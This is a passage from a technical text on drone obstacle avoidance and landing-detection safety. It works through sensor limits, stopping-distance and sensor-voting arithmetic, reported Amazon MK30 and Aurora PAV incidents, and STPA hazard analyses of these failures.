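Here $z$ is the distance, $f$ the focal length in pixels and $B$ the gap between the cameras. For example, two cameras 10 centimetres apart, with images 640 pixels wide and a 90-degree field of view, have a focal length of 320 pixels. An object 10 metres away shifts by 3.2 pixels between the two images, and one 20 metres away shifts by 1.6. A matching error of a quarter of a pixel changes the measured distance by about 0.8 metres for the nearer object and 3 metres for the farther one.

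Thin objects are harder still. At 10 metres each pixel of this camera covers about 3 centimetres, so a cable 1 centimetre thick fills only a third of a pixel. A horizontal cable also looks the same along its whole length, so even if it appears in both images, the software can't match points on it between them.

A laser scanner measures distance directly, but only where a beam lands. *Stream Function-Based Navigation for Complex Quadcopter Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) describes a simulated quadcopter whose scanner has one beam per degree and a range of 3.5 metres. At full range the beams are 6 centimetres apart, so the scanner can miss a pole thinner than that. A scanner that sweeps a single plane also misses a cable above or below that plane. Glass lets much of the beam through or reflects it away from the sensor, and a camera may instead record the room behind the glass or a reflection of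 the sky. Low sun can wash out part of an image, and raindrops can blur it or produce false points.

The detection software has to separate real points from noise, and a cable may produce so few points that it looks like noise. If the software requires more points before the drone reacts, the drone is less likely to swerve for raindrops but more likely to fail to detect a cable.

Because the sensors cover only part of the drone's surroundings at any moment, the software usually keeps recent measurements in a local map. The designer has to decide whether the map treats unmeasured space as free or blocked. The drone may fly into a window if that space is treated as free, but may be unable to move in glare or fog if it is treated as blocked. The map also depends on the state estimator, so if the position estimate drifts by a metre, every wall already in the map will be a metre out of place relative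 to the drone.

In the last step, the avoidance software sends its command to the flight controller. PX4-Avoidance sends waypoints, which pass through the position and velocity loops like any others. The quadcopter with the 3.5-metre scanner sends PX4 an acceleration instead. This acts sooner but skips the speed limit in the position loop, so the avoidance software needs its own limit. Waypoints can also be hazardous, because an avoidance planner that has just detected a wall may suddenly move the target position. In Dao and colleagues' simulations, a sudden jump in the target position was enough to make a drone with little spare thrust lose control.

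### How much room a drone needs

A drone flying towards a wall at speed $v$ covers a distance $vt$ before it reacts, where $t$ is the delay between the obstacle coming into range and the start of braking. With a constant deceleration $a$ it then needs another $v^2/(2a)$ to stop:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 10 metres per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the drone travels 3 metres during the delay and 10 metres while braking, so it needs 13 metres to stop. The table changes one condition at a time.

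| Condition | Delay | Braking | Distance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case, 10 m/s | 0.3 s | 5 m/s² | 13.0 m |
| Slower reaction | 0.6 s | 5 m/s² | 16.0 m |
| Heavy parcel | 0.3 s | 3.2 m/s² | 18.5 m |
| Strong tailwind | 0.3 s | 3 m/s² | 19.7 m |
| Higher speed, 15 m/s | 0.3 s | 5 m/s² | 27.0 m |

A tailwind lengthens the stop because the drone has to use part of its horizontal thrust to resist the wind. With the heavy parcel in the earlier example, the drone needs 95 per cent of its maximum thrust to hold height, which limits its braking. In both cases the obstacle sensor works correctly, but the drone still hits a wall that it detected 15 metres away. A specification for obstacle avoidance has to state how much braking stability control must provide, and somebody has to check that figure with the heaviest parcel and the strongest permitted wind.

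Braking also takes time to build up. To decelerate at 5 metres per second squared, a multirotor has to lean back by about 27 degrees. With the attitude gains that Dao and colleagues used, the time taken to reach that tilt adds roughly 2.4 metres to the stopping distance from 10 metres per second. An engineer who measures the delay only until the planner issues its command leaves out this extra distance.

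Turned round, the formula gives the highest speed at which a drone can stop within the distance $d$ at which it detects an obstacle:

$$v_{max} = \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2ad} - at$$

With the scanner's range of 3.5 metres, the starting delay and braking limit the drone to 4.6 metres per second, and the tailwind reduces this to 3.8. The calculation should use the distance at which the sensor reliably detects the obstacle on the route that is hardest to detect. If a drone's camera detects a house at 40 metres and a cable at 3, its safe speed is about 4 metres per second wherever there may be cables.

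Swerving can take less room. To move sideways by a distance $y$ without slowing down, the drone needs

$$d = vt + v\sqrt{\frac{2y}{a}}$$

In the starting case, a sideways shift of 1 metre takes 9.3 metres of forward travel, compared with 13 metres for braking. Swerving takes less distance than braking when the required shift is below $v^2/(8a)$, here 2.5 metres, so it suits a pole, while braking suits a wall. But swerving, unlike braking, takes the drone outside the space it has already observed, so the software must first confirm that the new space is empty.

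### Avoiding another aircraft

Stopping may not help against an aircraft, which could fly into a hovering drone. There is also less time to react. A light aircraft flying at 50 metres per second and a delivery drone flying at 30 would close a gap of 800 metres in 10 seconds if they approached head-on. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon approaches this problem, known as detect and avoid (DAA), for its current delivery drone, the MK30. The MK30 detects other aircraft reliably only within a kilometre, and its manoeuvre takes several seconds to reach full effect.

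The manoeuvre studied is pre-programmed. The drone keeps its forward speed and moves to the edge of an imaginary tube, 30 metres in radius, around its planned route. It flies along the edge and starts to return 20 seconds after the manoeuvre began. The drone does not revise the manoeuvre once it has begun, so the software has to choose the right direction at the start.

Callari and colleagues compared two ways for a drone to avoid another aircraft using a camera. One steers the drone directly away from the point where the other aircraft is predicted to pass closest. The other steers it at right angles to a plane that contains both aircraft's directions of flight. The camera measures direction well, but its main weakness is that it measures distance badly. Errors in distance scatter the other aircraft's predicted positions, mostly within that plane. The first method can keep the drone inside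 the plane, while the second steers it away from most of the places where the other aircraft could be.

The simulations covered 10,000 encounters, each run with and without a manoeuvre. A collision here means an aircraft came within about 7 metres horizontally and 3.5 metres vertically, or within 17.5 metres if it was a balloon.

| Result in 10,000 encounters | Away from the predicted point | Away from the plane |
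|---|---|---|
| Collisions with no manoeuvre | 980 | 980 |
| Collisions prevented | 947 | 955 |
| Collisions not prevented | 33 | 25 |
| New collisions caused by the manoeuvre | 48 | 9 |
| Total with the manoeuvre | 81 | 34 |
| Share of the original number | 8.3% | 3.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from causing fewer new collisions. The simpler method caused collisions in 48 encounters that the drone would have passed safely if it had done nothing. A test that counted only the collisions each method prevented would have shown almost no difference between them.

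The overall percentages overstate how well both methods work, because hot-air balloons account for 566 of the 980 original collisions and the drone avoided all but one of these. Without the balloons, 19 per cent of collisions remain with the simpler method and 8 per cent with the other. The ranking depends on the space available. When Callari and colleagues allowed only 15 metres of movement up or down, the simpler method did better, with 8.8 per cent of collisions remaining against 12.7 per cent. The restriction affected the second method more because it mostly climbs or descends.

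The route planner has to keep the whole tube clear of fixed obstacles, because the drone may suddenly move 30 metres to any side. The software can also mistake the tip of a cell tower for an aircraft that is barely moving. If such an object is directly ahead, the second method moves the drone sideways, because descending would keep it in line with the tower.

### Four ways "avoid" becomes unsafe

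The table applies the four types of unsafe control action to the command. The scenarios are invented, and the table lists one of many possible remedies for each.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Loss scenario | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | No command to avoid while the drone flies towards a window | Laser light passes through the glass, and the map counts the missing echo as free space | Count unmeasured space near buildings as blocked |
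| Missing | No command to avoid while the drone climbs towards a cable | No sensor covers the sector above the drone | Climb only through space that a sensor has just scanned |
| Given | The drone brakes on a clear route with another drone close behind | Raindrops on the lens produce a false detection | Confirm the obstacle with a second kind of sensor |
| Given | The drone swerves from a pole into a tree | The software checks the path ahead but not the escape path | Check the whole manoeuvre before starting it |
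| Too late | The drone starts braking 8 metres from a wall at 10 m/s | Low sun hides the wall until the drone is close | Slow down when image quality falls |
| Stopped too soon | The drone turns back towards its route before it has passed the end of a wall | The wall leaves the camera's view, and the software deletes it from the map | Keep obstacles in the map until the drone has passed them |
| Held too long | The drone waits in front of an open gap until its battery runs low | The map still contains a lorry that has driven away | Delete obstacles that a new scan does not confirm |

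Some of these requirements conflict. Keeping old obstacles in the map prevents the early turn but makes the long wait more likely, unless the software distinguishes "scanned and found empty" from "not scanned recently". Waiting for a second sensor prevents false alarms but adds to the delay, and a drone flying at 10 metres per second travels another metre in each extra tenth of a second.

Late manoeuvres occur readily in experiments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Autonomous Decision-Making for Cooperative UAVs* (2025) reports that a real drone flew past a single cardboard obstacle but clipped the obstacles when there were several, because the guidance did not allow for its momentum. Adding an emergency override that pushed the drone away from anything within 60 centimetres helped considerably in a small indoor arena. But by the stopping formula, with the delay and braking of the starting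 case, 60 centimetres is enough only at speeds up to about 1.4 metres per second. *SIGN* (2025) attributes failures in simulated flights past poles mainly to a collision predictor whose inaccurate estimates delayed the manoeuvre.

A blocked escape path is harder to test, because the tester has to obstruct the drone from two sides. Amazon did this in February 2025 by placing a cart below an MK30 and flying another drone above it, and the test ended in a collision, according to the NTSB.

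### Two drones and one crane

The MK30 cruises on wings and uses six propellers to take off, deliver and land. On 1 October 2025, two MK30s hit the same mobile crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. Nobody was hurt, but both drones were badly damaged. The times below come from the NTSB's factual reports on the two flights, as republished by the independent website NTSB Reports.

| Time | Event |
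|---|---|
| 05:30 | The crane arrives at the building site |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers erect the crane |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone climbs and departs |
| 09:49:03 | Its data stop about 46 metres west of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone climbs and departs |
| 09:58:04 | The second drone begins to descend from about 61 metres above the ground |
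| 09:58:08 | Contact ends about 49 metres east of the crane, at a height of about 18 metres |

The crew normally scanned in the morning and around midday, so a crane that went up just after the morning scan could go unnoticed for hours. The weather was clear and calm, which rules out rain and gusts but not glare or a boom too thin for the sensors to detect in time.

The recorded heights are not fully consistent. The drones' planned height was about 200 feet (61 metres), but the crane operator estimated that the crane reached 197 feet and that the drones struck it at between 150 and 165. Either the operator's estimates are too low, or the first drone was lower than its data indicated or had already started to descend when it struck. The second drone's rapid descent could have been a fall after the impact, since its track ended beyond the crane, but the NTSB Reports (2025) record of that flight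 does not confirm this.

An Amazon spokesperson quoted in FOX Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation* said an internal review left the company confident that "there wasn't an issue with the drones or the technology that supports them". Amazon still added visual inspections to look for cranes and other moving obstructions. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, an American pilots' organisation, argued instead that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes pointed to a systemic problem, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

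Amazon's statement could be true in the sense that every part met its specification, as on the Mars Polar Lander. The NTSB's factual reports give no probable cause and do not establish whether the sensors missed the crane, the software rejected the detection or the manoeuvre came too late. At its top cruising speed of 73 miles per hour (33 metres per second), the MK30 would cover the last 46 metres in 1.4 seconds.

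The second strike would have been easier to prevent than the first. The second drone departed more than seven minutes after the first stopped sending data. A rule that closes a route whenever a drone on it stops transmitting would have kept the second drone on the ground, even with the same sensors. The rule would also close routes after harmless radio faults, but a short delay to a few parcels is a minor drawback.

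### Cables above back gardens

On 18 November 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone caught an internet cable while climbing away from a delivery in Waco, Texas. Reuters' *FAA probes Amazon after delivery drone snaps internet cable in Texas* cites video of one propeller becoming entangled, after which the motors shut down and the drone came down under control. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, said the drone had struck a wire. It opened an investigation, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) did not.

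The drone's strike on the internet cable was a loss under the definitions used here, because the cable needed repair and the propellers were damaged. An Amazon spokesperson told reporters, "This was not a crash," according to The Independent's *Amazon under federal investigation after delivery drone cuts internet cable*. Amazon said the drone had made a "safe contingent landing" as designed. In this emergency procedure, as FLYING describes it, the drone looks for a clear place and lands. The procedure may well have prevented an injury, but it began after the strike, so it limited the damage from a missing avoidance command and does not show that avoidance worked.

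In a similar but more serious strike a year later, on 20 November 2026, an MK30 hit a fibre-optic cable as it climbed away from a delivery to a house in Huntington Woods, near Detroit. CNN reported that the customer, Jim Brennan, saw it come up underneath the wire, lose a propeller and struggle to fly. It came down on a neighbour's garage. According to the FAA's preliminary report, quoted by Mint, the drone also became entangled in power lines. Nobody was hurt, but the MK30 weighs just under 80 pounds (36 kilograms) empty, and the neighbour pointed out that on a summer evening his family might have been outside.

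Amazon said that such incidents were extremely rare and that it would use its findings to improve the service. At nearly 6,000 deliveries a day, even one cable strike per million deliveries would mean about two a year. Michigan Public reported that the NTSB was still gathering information and had not decided whether to investigate.

Amazon has said the MK30's perception system can navigate around obstacles that satellite images may miss, such as clotheslines. The cables in Waco and Huntington Woods were about as thin as a clothesline, so the two strikes are good evidence that the system does not detect such objects reliably in every direction, though they do not show how often it succeeds. Michael Healander, whose company Airspace Link coordinates drone traffic, said in WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable* that some low-altitude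 obstacles are not mapped well enough, and suggested more detection on the aircraft.

Both drones had come down without touching the cable and hit it on the way up. A drone that climbs back along its own descent path would usually miss the cable again, provided that wind and position errors do not shift it sideways by more than the original clearance. Requiring drones to do this takes little effort to implement and works even for a cable that no sensor can detect. The requirement also needs a limit on sideways drift while the drone hovers to release the package.

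A third MK30 hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, on 4 February 2026. Amazon said the drone was in vertical flight at the time, according to BGR's *Amazon Drone Failed Miserably And Crashed Into An Apartment Building*. UAS Vision's *Amazon Delivery Drone Crashes in North Texas* reported that month that the cause was unknown. A position error, a gust or a missed detection could each make a drone hit a wall, so the collision alone does not show that obstacle avoidance failed.

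### Searching for layouts that defeat the software

Engineers can use simulation to look for situations in which obstacle avoidance fails before a drone meets them outdoors. Since 2024, software-testing researchers have run competitions in which programs arrange obstacles to try to make PX4-Avoidance fail. The aim, according to ICST's *UAV Testing Competition*, is to make the simulated drone crash or stray far from its path. The obstacles are upright boxes, and a layout counts as critical if the drone comes within 1.5 metres of one. An approach closer than 25 centimetres earns the most points.

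Each realistic simulation takes minutes, and in 2025 and 2026 an entrant could run only 100 per mission. Shrinah and Eder, the overall winners in 2025, saved time with a rough simulator that ran about ten times faster. It kept the real planner but replaced the physics with simple rules, such as a constant top speed of 3 metres per second. Their program ran the realistic simulation only for layouts that looked dangerous in the rough one.

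They also exploited the planner's known bias towards paths that point at the destination. Their first box lies at an angle across the route, so that the drone follows its shorter side. The second stands at right angles to the first, close behind it and 1.75 times as long. When the drone rounds the first box and turns back towards its destination, the second box is in the way, and the drone has to squeeze through an S-shaped bend. This is the early turn from the table above, and it suggests repairing the planner by giving clearance more weight just after the drone passes an obstacle.

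In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) replaced the rough simulator with a small neural network. They first simulated 2,716 random layouts, and 265 (about 10 per cent) were critical. They trained the network on these results to predict the smallest distance between drone and obstacle. The program then generated many layouts, discarded those that the network rated safe and simulated the rest. Over three missions, 375 of 900 simulations (42 per cent) were critical. In another 73, the drone failed to finish its mission within 500 seconds, which would be a loss for a delivery company even without a collision.

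The program selected its 20 best layouts for each mission under the 2025 rules, and repeated simulations confirmed 58 of the 60 as critical. Under the same rules, the 2025 winner had 24 confirmed layouts.

The network's predictions were typically off by 0.5 metres on the simple straight route used for training and by 0.7 to 1.5 metres on the competition missions. The largest errors came on missions whose route crossed the obstacle area two or three times. An error of 1.5 metres is as large as the limit for a critical layout, so the network is useful for choosing what to simulate but cannot replace the simulation.

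The 42 per cent figure is also not an estimate of how often PX4-Avoidance would fail in use, because the program that generated the layouts was searching for failures. Nor do the 375 layouts represent 375 different faults. Shrinah and colleagues scored highest for variety of obstacles under the 2026 rules, but third or fourth out of four for variety of flight paths, so many of their layouts may expose the same weakness. A rival program, TLQD, produced far more varied flights but only 21 confirmed critical layouts.

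All these programs search mainly for bad decisions about large, solid objects. A layout of upright boxes contains no cables, windows or crane booms, and a drone like the MK30 would need tests with all of them before delivering to back gardens. The same search could vary the thickness and height of a cable, the angle of the sun and the weight of the parcel, if the simulator reproduces how a camera or laser responds to each.

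## Accidents that cross subsystem boundaries, and analysis of the whole control loop

Searches for dangerous obstacle layouts test one subsystem while the other two work normally. But a fault in one subsystem can cause harm through another, and some flight software, such as landing detection, belongs to none of the three. The autopilot has to detect touchdown so that it can stop the motors. If it stops them too early, the drone falls, and if it leaves them running, the propellers can injure somebody. Navigation supplies the height measurement and stability control issues the motor commands, so specialists in either could reasonably assume that somebody else had checked the landing detection logic.

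### Two shutdowns in four minutes

On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing new software on its MK30 delivery drones near Pendleton, Oregon. Shortly before 10 a.m., one drone dropped a package at a dummy house and flew back to its landing pad. At 217 feet (66 metres) above the ground, it cut power to all six propellers. Four minutes later, another MK30 cut power to its propellers at 183 feet (56 metres). Without air resistance, a fall from 66 metres would take 3.7 seconds and end at 36 metres per second.

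These details come from a Bloomberg report, republished by Claims Journal as *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). The MK30 measured its height with a lidar, which times laser pulses reflected from the ground. According to investigators' documents that Bloomberg reviewed, a software update had made the lidar more prone to false readings in rain. These readings caused the software to register a landing and stop the motors. DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025) adds that the update had increased the lidar's sensitivity. This is plausible because a more sensitive receiver can pick up weak echoes from raindrops just below the drone.

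Rain's role is less certain than the headlines suggest. FLYING reports that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. The probable cause, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, is a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update, and it does not mention weather. A light shower can miss a weather station, so the accounts may be compatible, and they agree on the software update and the false altitude. A design that stops the motors on one false reading is dangerous whatever the cause of that reading. Amazon found that dust in Arizona could sometimes disturb an altitude sensor, though it said this had never caused a safety problem in service.

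The older MK27 had a lidar and two squat switches, metal prongs under the drone that the ground pushes in at touchdown. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that the MK27 confirmed a landing only when two of the three sensors agreed. Amazon left the switches off the MK30. Bloomberg could not find out why, but one source pointed out that the newer drone drops packages from about 13 feet and does not have to land in customers' gardens. Three people familiar with the crashes said a backup like the switches might have prevented them.

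Amazon rejected that conclusion. Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, called the reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented an accident. She added that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the MK30 was safer than its predecessors. Switches can jam or break, but if Bloomberg's description of the MK27 is right, its logic would have prevented this particular shutdown, because two untouched switches would have outvoted the lidar. Amazon has since combined several sensor inputs so that one bad lidar reading cannot cause an accident, which suggests that one bad reading was enough to cause an accident in December. The FAA approved a test plan covering the new altitude software on 12 March 2025, according to FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action*.

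Separate analyses would have caught parts of this. A failure table for the lidar would probably include "reads too low", but the effect depends on what other software does with the reading. A navigation specialist might expect the drone to hold the wrong height. A fault tree for stability control would include the loss of all thrust, with causes such as a flat battery or failed speed controllers, but on 16 December the motors worked and did what the software commanded. Unless somebody had given landing detection its own branch, neither analysis would show that a false echo could stop the six propellers.

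Amazon sorts hazards into functional (software and hardware), human and environmental ones. If Bloomberg's account is right, the December crashes were both functional and environmental, because the rain was dangerous only after the software update. Amazon also tests its drones by injecting failures, for example by stopping one motor in flight or disabling the main flight computer. These are good tests of whether the drone survives a broken part, but to find the December fault, a tester would have to feed a believable but false height reading to a drone with nothing broken.

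The test programme did expose the fault, at a closed site where nobody was hurt. Amazon says such flights are meant to push the aircraft past their limits. But the first drone was returning from a routine practice delivery, so it crashed without an extreme manoeuvre.

### A vibration that registered as a landing

An experimental air taxi crashed at Manassas, Virginia, on 4 June 2019 despite having squat switches. Aurora Flight Sciences' Passenger Air Vehicle (PAV) had eight lift motors and a maximum weight of 900 pounds (408 kilograms). It carried two simulated occupants and was flown by a pilot on the ground. According to the NTSB, the pilot was flying a series of sideways and forward movements above the runway when the engineers noticed brief gaps in the data and abnormal motor speeds. They decided to end the flight, and the pilot commanded an automatic landing. After the aircraft descended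 slightly, all eight motors went to idle, and it dropped onto the runway and broke its tail booms.

The autopilot registered a landing if the squat switches closed or if it measured a spike in jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A touchdown produces a large jerk because the ground stops the aircraft abruptly. Unfortunately, so does a rapid vibration. For a vibration with peak acceleration $a$ and frequency $f$, the peak jerk is

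$$j = 2\pi f a$$

In an invented example, a touchdown changes the acceleration by 10 metres per second squared in a twentieth of a second, which is a jerk of 200 metres per second cubed. A vibration of only 2 metres per second squared, at 20 cycles per second, has a peak jerk of 251 metres per second cubed. A fairly small vibration can therefore pass a threshold that engineers chose for a hard bump.

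Aurora had set its threshold from accelerations measured earlier. On this flight the frame resonated, vibrating strongly at one of its natural frequencies, and carried the vibration into the flight controller. The jerk passed the threshold only briefly, but long enough to trigger the landing logic. The aircraft also carried a radar altimeter, which measures height with radio waves, but the landing logic did not use it in this test configuration.

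Each specialist could have done careful work and still missed this. A structural engineer would ask whether the resonance could crack a boom, and a control engineer whether it could corrupt the attitude estimate, but the vibration reached the motors by another route. One command to idle also removes the thrust of all eight motors, so having eight protects the drone less than it appears to in a fault tree, where all eight are unlikely to break at once.

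The team's decision to end the flight early may have contributed to the crash. The jerk test was part of the automatic landing sequence, so starting that sequence put the aircraft in the mode where a false landing detection could idle the motors. If the same vibration also caused the abnormal motor speeds, it led the team to land and then made the landing fail. The NTSB does not establish this link, but an analyst should still ask whether an emergency procedure relies on a sensor that the emergency may have disturbed.

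### How many sensors have to agree

Aurora's rule accepted either kind of evidence, while the MK27's reportedly needed two votes out of three. The difference is easy to calculate. Let $p$ be the chance that one sensor falsely indicates a landing at some point in a flight, and suppose that three sensors err independently. The chance of a false landing is

$$P_{\text{any}} = 1-(1-p)^3 \approx 3p \qquad\qquad P_{\text{two of three}} = 3p^2-2p^3 \approx 3p^2$$

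The same formulas apply in reverse to a missed landing, in which the drone is on the ground but the software does not register it. If each sensor misses a landing with probability $q$, the "any sensor" rule misses it only when all three sensors do, with probability $q^3$. The table assumes that each sensor falsely reports a landing once in 1,000 flights and misses a real one once in 100.

| Rule | False landing in the air | Missed landing on the ground |
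|---|---|---|
| Any of three sensors | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One sensor alone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Two of three | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| All three | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3 in 100 |

At Amazon's rate of about 6,000 flights a day, the "any sensor" rule would make 18 drones a day shut off their motors in flight. Requiring two of the three sensors to agree would reduce that to one drone about every eight weeks. Requiring all three would almost eliminate false landing detections but leave about 180 drones a day on the ground with their motors running. The "any sensor" rule would be reasonable for a smoke alarm, where a missed event is much worse than a false one, but it is wrong for stopping a drone's motors, because a false landing detection in flight is worse than a missed one on the ground.

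The arithmetic depends on independence, and weather can destroy it. Suppose that a drone meets rain on one flight in 100. In rain each sensor has a 1 in 10 chance of giving a false landing, and in dry air it never does. Averaged over all flights, each sensor still errs once in 1,000, as in the table. But the chance that at least two err on the same flight is now

$$0.01\times\left(3\times0.1^2-2\times0.1^3\right)=2.8\times10^{-4}$$

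That is 93 times the earlier figure and would bring down about 12 drones a week in the same fleet. The shared power lead in the earlier fault-tree example raised the risk in much the same way, but here no part is broken and no sensor affects another. Rain concentrates the errors into the same few flights. If conditions were bad enough for each sensor to err on 60 per cent of flights, the vote would be wrong on 65 per cent, so a single sensor would do slightly better.

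Vibration has the same effect on sensors that share a frame. A second and third accelerometer on Aurora's aircraft would probably have picked up the resonance too and indicated a landing. The radar altimeter would have been much more useful because it measures something different. Counting sensors is therefore less informative than counting the physical effects they rely on. Even the MK27's vote had a weakness, because two of its three sensors were the same kind of switch. If mud or ice had held both switches in after take-off, the switches could have outvoted a correct lidar reading.

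A designer could also require the evidence to last for, say, a second before the motors stop. This would have helped against Aurora's brief spike, but not against steady rain. Alternatively, the autopilot could first reduce thrust by a tenth and check the accelerometers. A drone on the ground would stay still, while one in the air would accelerate downwards at about 1 metre per second squared. It would lose only 12 centimetres in half a second, and the autopilot could then restore the thrust. Strong vibration would make such a small acceleration harder to measure, although averaging over the half-second would remove much of this effect.

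### A drone above and a cart below

Two months after the double crash, on 21 February 2025, another MK30 crashed at Pendleton. This accident began with obstacle avoidance. Amazon was testing its safe contingent landing for use during the climb after a delivery. The team had put a cart in the delivery area. According to the NTSB, events followed in this order:

1. The MK30 hovered over the delivery point.
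2. Another employee deliberately flew a commercial drone above it.
3. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended.
4. On the way down it struck the cart and came to rest on the ground beside it.
5. It then made an unplanned vertical climb, began to oscillate and hit the ground.

The weather was clear with a light wind, and Amazon reported no mechanical failure before the accident. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the drone's failure to keep clear of an obstacle, which led to a loss of control.

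An analysis of obstacle avoidance could have identified the risk of a collision with the cart. It is sensible for a drone to descend when an aircraft is overhead and to stay up when a cart is underneath. A designer who tested each response separately might approve both, although the drone cannot carry out both at once. Moving sideways could have avoided both the aircraft and the cart if there was room. The test was set up to expose this kind of conflict, so in a sense it succeeded.

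The climb from the ground is harder to assign to one subsystem. The MK30 had come to a stop and was no longer obstructing anyone, so the accident would have ended there if the drone had correctly detected that it had landed and shut down its motors. The NTSB does not explain why it took off again. The software may have resumed the climb that the other drone had interrupted. It may have failed to register the landing because the drone was resting at an angle, or the estimated height may have been wrong. The oscillation also has several possible causes, including damage from the first impact, which would have made the stability controller's model of the drone inaccurate. A separate stability analysis would normally assume an undamaged drone that starts from level ground.

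Stricter landing logic may also have contributed. Amazon was reworking its altitude sensing that winter, and the table shows that requiring more evidence before registering a landing also causes more real landings to be missed. The NTSB's report does not confirm that this happened, but the possibility is a good reason to test any fix for false landing detections on a drone that has landed badly.

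The NTSB's standard categories also fit this accident awkwardly. The agency's findings include "Aircraft control - Pilot", although its account describes no command from the MK30's own pilot. Someone counting accidents by category could therefore classify a disagreement between automatic functions as human error.

### Following the command instead of the part

STPA starts from commands, so the analyst does not need to decide which subsystem landing detection belongs to. The analyst asks when "stop the motors" would be unsafe, and an obvious answer is "when the drone is in the air". The analyst then asks what could make a controller give the command in flight, and traces the control structure back from the motors to the landing logic and each sensor that feeds it.

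The table applies this to the three accidents. The December and Aurora scenarios follow the published accounts, while those for February are possibilities.

| Accident | Unsafe control action | Loss scenario | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MK30, December 2024 | The software stops the motors 66 metres up | An update makes the lidar report the ground too close, and no other sensor has to agree | A sensor that works on a different principle must also show the drone near the ground |
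| Aurora, June 2019 | The autopilot idles the motors in the air | Resonance exceeds the jerk threshold | The radar altimeter must confirm the landing |
| MK30, February 2025 | Obstacle avoidance commands a descent onto a cart | The software considers only the drone above | Check the whole escape path, including the space below |
| MK30, February 2025 | The autopilot commands a climb after the drone has hit the cart | The interrupted climb resumes | After a collision, stay on the ground until a person has inspected the drone |
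| MK30, February 2025 | Nothing stops the motors after touchdown | The drone rests at an angle, and the landing logic does not register contact | Test landing detection on slopes and beside obstacles |

Although the December crashes involved light and the Aurora crash involved vibration, the process model had the same error in both cases: a single variable, "landed", was wrong, and every motor depended on it. An analyst would therefore look for everything else that uses this variable. For example, "landed" may also trigger a reset of the height estimate or clear the integral terms, and either could be dangerous in mid-air too.

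Such a table is much easier to fill in after a crash than before one. A fairer test of the method is whether published analyses done without knowledge of the accidents identified these commands.

### Published studies of conventional drones

*Hazard Analysis and Safety Requirements for Small Drone Operations* (Plioutsias, Karanikas and Chatzimihailidou, 2017) analysed a generic small drone with rotors, a remote controller and a display. It started with three hazards: flying too close to the ground or an object on it, flying too close to another aircraft, and uncontrolled flight over a congested area. The operator could give nine commands, from "ascend" and "turn" to "deactivate" and "reactivate". The analysis identified 20 ways these commands could be unsafe, 31 causal factors and 70 safety requirements.

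One of the 20 is "deactivate" while the drone is airborne, and another is the failure to reactivate a drone that has shut down in the air. Two years before Aurora's crash and seven before Amazon's, the study had listed nearly the same command that stopped the motors in both accidents, but as a command from the operator. Plioutsias and colleagues deliberately limited their analysis to the interaction between the operator and the drone, so they did not examine the autopilot, which contained the landing logic that issued the command in both accidents.

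The study's table covers missing commands and commands that the operator should not have given, but not commands that come too late or last too long. Plioutsias and colleagues also left most combinations of conditions for later work. For example, the table separately lists climbing towards an aircraft overhead and descending when already at the lowest permitted height. The February accident could happen only with an aircraft above and an obstacle below at the same time.

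Plioutsias and colleagues compared their requirements with 19 popular drones from ten manufacturers. They assigned each requirement to one or more of the aviation authority, the manufacturer, the user and the drone's automation, and checked the drones against the requirements for all but the authority. The best drone met about 79 per cent of the automation requirements and the worst 21 per cent. The range was 30 to 78 per cent for the manufacturer's requirements and 29 to 75 per cent for the user's. Expensive drones generally did better. The rank correlation between price and the number of automation requirements met was 0.82 with April 2016 prices and 0.59 with May 2017 prices.

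These percentages come from the drones' manuals, so they measure documented functions. A manual could omit a useful safeguard or describe one that works badly. The percentages also count every requirement equally, from the size of text on a display to the response to a lost signal. They are reasonable evidence that manufacturers differed widely in 2017, but weak evidence about which drones were least likely to crash.

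*Integrating Vision Systems and STPA for Robust Landing and Take-Off* (Banik, Kim and colleagues, including Leveson and Thomas, 2024) examines the components inside the autopilot of an experimental aircraft. The aircraft takes off vertically, tilts its rotors for forward flight and finds its landing pad with a camera and a printed marker. The top level of the control structure shows a pilot, a ground station, a guidance controller and an autopilot. Lower levels divide the autopilot into its controllers, then the multirotor controller into the position, velocity, attitude and rate loops, and the estimator into its sensor-processing modules.

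More detailed analysis produces more specific causes. For "no motor commands during take-off or landing", one of the eight unsafe control actions, the paper suggests that software in the multirotor controller might fail to work out how to share the thrust among the motors. For "motor commands continue after landing", it suggests that the estimated height might be below the target. In the cascade, if the target is 2 metres and the drone is standing on the ground with an estimated height of zero, the position loop commands a climb. The same mechanism could have lifted the damaged MK30 off the ground in February, though nothing in the accident report confirms it. The paper proposes a second altitude measurement as a remedy.

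Yet the published scenarios for missing motor commands do not include a false landing, which had already destroyed Aurora's aircraft. The list was never meant to be complete, since Banik and colleagues worked out only two of their four classes of scenario. Still, the team included the method's two leading teachers and did not include this cause even though it examined the relevant part of the autopilot.

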